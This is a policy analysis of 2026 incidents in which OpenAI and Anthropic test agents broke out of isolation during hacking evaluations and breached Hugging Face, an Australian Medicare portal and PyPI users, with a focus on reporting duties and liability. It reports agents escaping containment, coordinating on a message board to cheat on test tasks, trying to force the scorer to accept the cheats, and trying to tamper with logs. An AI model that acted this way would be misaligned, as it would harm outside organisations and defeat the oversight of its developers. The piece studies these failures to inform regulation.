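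OpenAI had its first warning more than six weeks before the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had been leaving each other messages on an internal system since May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about this message board or understand what it meant. The people who could have stopped the tests were therefore unaware that isolation had failed, even though one team could see it.

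About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. They were looking for the answers to their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. In a summary with the same title as the investigators' report, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs.

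Tracing the attack to OpenAI took records from both companies. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but could not tell whose model was behind them. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and had seen the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. If either company had kept poor logs, they might never have made the connection.

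California says that Hugging Face alerted OpenAI, while OpenAI gives more credit to its own alert on 19 July. That alert concerned OpenAI's internal systems, and staff saw no link to Hugging Face until the next day. By either account, OpenAI did not notice the attack on an outside company while it was happening.

### The isolation that failed

OpenAI relied on controls over network traffic to keep the test agents off the internet. These were a hard limit, but they let some traffic through because some work needed software packages or web pages from outside. OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. The isolation failed in May and again in July, within a day of the tests resuming.

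Few other safeguards backed up the network controls. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure what the models could do without them. It later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. That is a large improvement for a learned safeguard, but as a rough illustration, a hundredth of 700 agents is still seven, and a single agent may be enough to cause a breach.

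On 20 July, OpenAI cut off all outbound network access from its research test machines, so a total block had been possible all along. The block delayed work that needed the internet.

Shutting down the models was harder. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down every job that used the main model or closely related models, but on 29 July they found one more version still running. OpenAI missed it for six days even though the models were on its own servers and nobody was resisting the shutdown. An official who relied on the company's 23 July confirmation would have been wrong, which is a good reason to require shutdown drills and check the results.

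Later events suggest that OpenAI's monitoring improved faster than its hard limits. California alleges that on 20 September another agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Reportedly, OpenAI noticed within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

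### Which authorities had to hear about it

According to Commission officials, OpenAI told the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises frontier models, before it disclosed the incident publicly. So the notice probably came within about a day of OpenAI making the connection, well within the five days the voluntary code allows for a serious cybersecurity breach.

It is less clear whether the AI Act required this notice. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems and never adapted to models. The definition covers serious harm to property, but "property" appears to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. The Commission says in its guidelines that serious cybersecurity breaches also count, but the guidelines do not bind courts.

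The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market. An internal model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, during the incident. The Institute thinks Sol's involvement is the more natural basis for a duty to report. If only the internal model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting the incident.

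OpenAI did not report an earlier incident to the AI Office. In May, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords or keys. OpenAI promptly reported the later breach, which Hugging Face had already made public.

California's Office of Emergency Services had no right to a report of the hack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson added that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That principle is reasonable, but it is hard to defend exempting an attack by hundreds of agents whose developer did not know they had escaped.

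Governor Newsom has since ordered state agencies to recommend a better definition. The Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring developers to report whenever a model gets around their controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, even if no one is harmed. Both can be proved from logs, so the proposal avoids SB 53's hard questions about deception and increased risk. With California's 15-day deadline, it would probably have required a report by about 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Officials might not have acted on that report, but they would have had time to ask why the tests were continuing.

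The outside investigators learned more than any official did, but on OpenAI's terms. They agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure. OpenAI also set the period they could study, which was 26 June to 13 July according to Mission Local and 7 to 13 July according to Greenblatt. Neither period includes the warnings in May. The investigation therefore produced a detailed account of the agents' conduct but little information about the company's conduct, which is what a regulator or a jury would most need to judge.

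According to The Decoder, METR has said that a thorough inquiry would require investigators to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The Commission could demand much of this, but the three American states could not under their AI laws.

### What Hugging Face could claim

Agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code. IBTimes UK reports that Hugging Face found the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed related to the tests. So the company's main loss was probably the cost of investigating and cleaning up.

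The facts that such a victim usually struggles to prove would be easy to prove here, because OpenAI has named its own models, dated their actions and admitted that it could have responded sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as an account of several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, which would be strong evidence of carelessness.

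The main obstacle is the negligence rule on clean-up costs. Hugging Face would have a better chance with a trespass claim. It could argue that the agents impaired its machines, as *Intel v. Hamidi* requires, by taking administrator control and running programs on them. But trespass normally requires an intentional act, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to interact with Hugging Face at all.

Hugging Face also has reasons not to sue. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, but after OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In September, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, as Singh reports. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so it has a commercial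 reason to avoid a legal dispute with OpenAI, one of the largest.

The state of California did sue, on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants an injunction, penalties and the restoration of money that people and organisations lost through OpenAI's practices. Hugging Face may still get nothing, because none of the money it lost in the breach went to OpenAI. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), a private suit under the same Unfair Competition Law, California's Supreme Court limited restitution to money or property that the defendant had obtained from the victim.

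California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from practices the state calls risky, the Associated Press reports. That could deter other developers much more than a penalty of $2,500 per violation. But a judge would have to work out how much profit came from testing models carelessly, and most of those models were never on sale.

### The official inquiries at the end of 2026

None of the inquiries has yet produced a public finding on whether OpenAI broke the law. The table gives the latest step that each body has made public:

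| Body | Latest public step | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Requests for documents, sent in late August | Information and access to models, with fines for refusal |
| California Attorney General | Lawsuit filed on 16 November | Documents and testimony, through the court |
| Federal Trade Commission | Demand on 26 October for testimony from Anthropic executives | Documents and testimony |
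| US Senate | 16 questions to OpenAI, due by 1 October | Nothing by letter; documents and testimony by subpoena |
| Arizona Attorney General | Criminal investigation, made public on 18 November | Evidence under the state's criminal law |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has asked for the most information. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Twelve days later it demanded testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). By 4 November it had announced no action against either company and no date for the testimony.

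The inquiry also covers METR. This may only be because METR holds useful evidence, but other evaluators could conclude that investigating a breach will draw them into a legal case. If an evaluator is a witness and not a target, officials should say so publicly.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, told Reuters in September that logs showed AI systems following their instructions, not acting on their own. OpenAI says no human directed the attack on Hugging Face. These statements could both be true, because OpenAI told its agents to solve a hacking test but did not tell them to attack Hugging Face. Which description is better matters little to a court, because a developer can be careless in what it asks its agents to do as well as in how it contains them.

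Ferguson also co-chairs a task force, created by President Trump, that has ordered all AI companies to report security incidents immediately. The order partly fills the gap in federal law for now. Infobae, citing Ars Technica, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had been slow to report some incidents.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened the Senate inquiry in September. He called it reckless that OpenAI had continued testing after it detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress, and of the subpoena power, on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). After that, Hawley's questions can be backed by subpoena only if a Democratic chair takes them up. This could well happen, because senators of both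 parties have questioned OpenAI about the breach.

Arizona is investigating a different matter, the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents", according to Thomas's *Arizona investigating OpenAI, other firms over possible rogue agents*. Of the inquiries in the table, only Arizona's could lead directly to criminal charges, although most crimes of this kind require intent.

### Australia's Medicare portal

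In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days after finding out and more than two months after the event.

OpenAI gave notice long after a 72-hour deadline like New York's would have passed, but no such deadline applied. New York's law was not yet in force, and the American definitions exclude an agent that reads files without injuring anyone, for the same reasons they exclude the Hugging Face breach. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU AI Office.

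OpenAI spent August searching millions of old runs for behaviour like that in the Hugging Face breach, and may have found this breach that way. If so, an unrelated victim's complaint contributed more to the discovery than any safeguard around the portal. On 16 September, six days after telling Australia, the company published a framework in which it promised to disclose incidents "even when significance is uncertain". The promise is welcome, but OpenAI can withdraw it.

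Liability would be difficult to use here. California refers in its complaint to attacks on foreign government databases that held sensitive health information, probably including this one. If the agent opened patients' records, those patients could consider suing for serious invasion of privacy, which Australian law has allowed since June 2025. But they would have to show that the invasion was intentional or reckless, not just careless. They would also have to know that it had happened, and only OpenAI or the government could tell them.

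### Anthropic's missing isolation

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. One model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, la California fa causa*. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April.

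Unlike OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's did not have to get past a barrier, because the isolation its tests relied on was missing. Anthropic's preparation was therefore worse than OpenAI's, but its agents' behavior was less alarming, since they were doing roughly what the test required against targets that were supposed to be imitations.

The difference matters most for inspection. An inspector with no knowledge of AI who tried to open an outside website from one of Anthropic's test machines would probably have found the fault in seconds. The same check at OpenAI might well have failed to connect and wrongly suggested that the agents were contained, because they got out through flaws that nobody had yet discovered. Simple inspections are good at finding missing limits but much worse at finding flaws in limits that are in place.

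Negligence would also be easier to prove against Anthropic. The missing precaution was a connection test that costs almost nothing, so leaving it out is careless under the Learned Hand formula even if the chance of harm was small. But the three organisations and the owners of the 15 systems would face the same rule on clean-up costs as Hugging Face. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not require a report of these breaches either.

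### Breaches that nobody has counted

These three cases are not a fair sample of what happens in testing. The public knows about them because a victim noticed the breach or a developer searched for it, and the developer then disclosed it. California alleges that OpenAI had made public only 27 of the more than 80 incidents in which it admits losing control of agents in testing. On those figures, at least two-thirds of the known incidents were still unpublished in November. Not every loss of control is a successful attack, so these figures are not a count of the outsiders harmed.

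They also leave out any escape that OpenAI itself missed. Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by comparing two separate catches, and the same method could estimate how many escapes were missed. Suppose that in one year developers found 60 escapes in their logs, victims found 40 in theirs, and 20 were in both. Developers then found half of the escapes that victims found. If they also found half of all escapes, there were 120 in total. The two lists together contain 80, so neither group found the other 40.

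The method works only if the two lists are independent. Noisy attacks are easier for everyone to spot, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Neither list exists, because no law requires developers to report every escape or victims to report every intrusion that might have come from an agent. Without those lists, the three disclosed cases cannot show whether such breaches are rare or common.

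The table separates what the public record supports from what is only inferred:

| Instrument | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical limits | **Record:** network controls failed to keep agents in, and OpenAI imposed a total block only afterwards. **Inferred:** a total block from the start would have made the attack much less likely | **Record:** nothing kept the agent out of non-public files | **Record:** they prevented nothing, because the isolation was absent |
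| Inspection | **Record:** no official check came before the breach. Invited investigators later revealed the agents' conduct. **Inferred:** a duty to report the May escape would have given officials a month's warning | **Record:** OpenAI discovered the access about two months later and then told the government. **Inferred:** the search that followed the Hugging Face breach uncovered it | **Record:** Anthropic disclosed the breaches about three months after the earliest tests. **Inferred:** a simple connection test would have revealed the fault |
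| Civil liability | **Record:** California's suit is pending. **Inferred:** Hugging Face could prove carelessness but might not recover its costs | **Inferred:** patients would struggle to prove intent or recklessness | **Inferred:** victims could prove carelessness easily but might not recover their costs |
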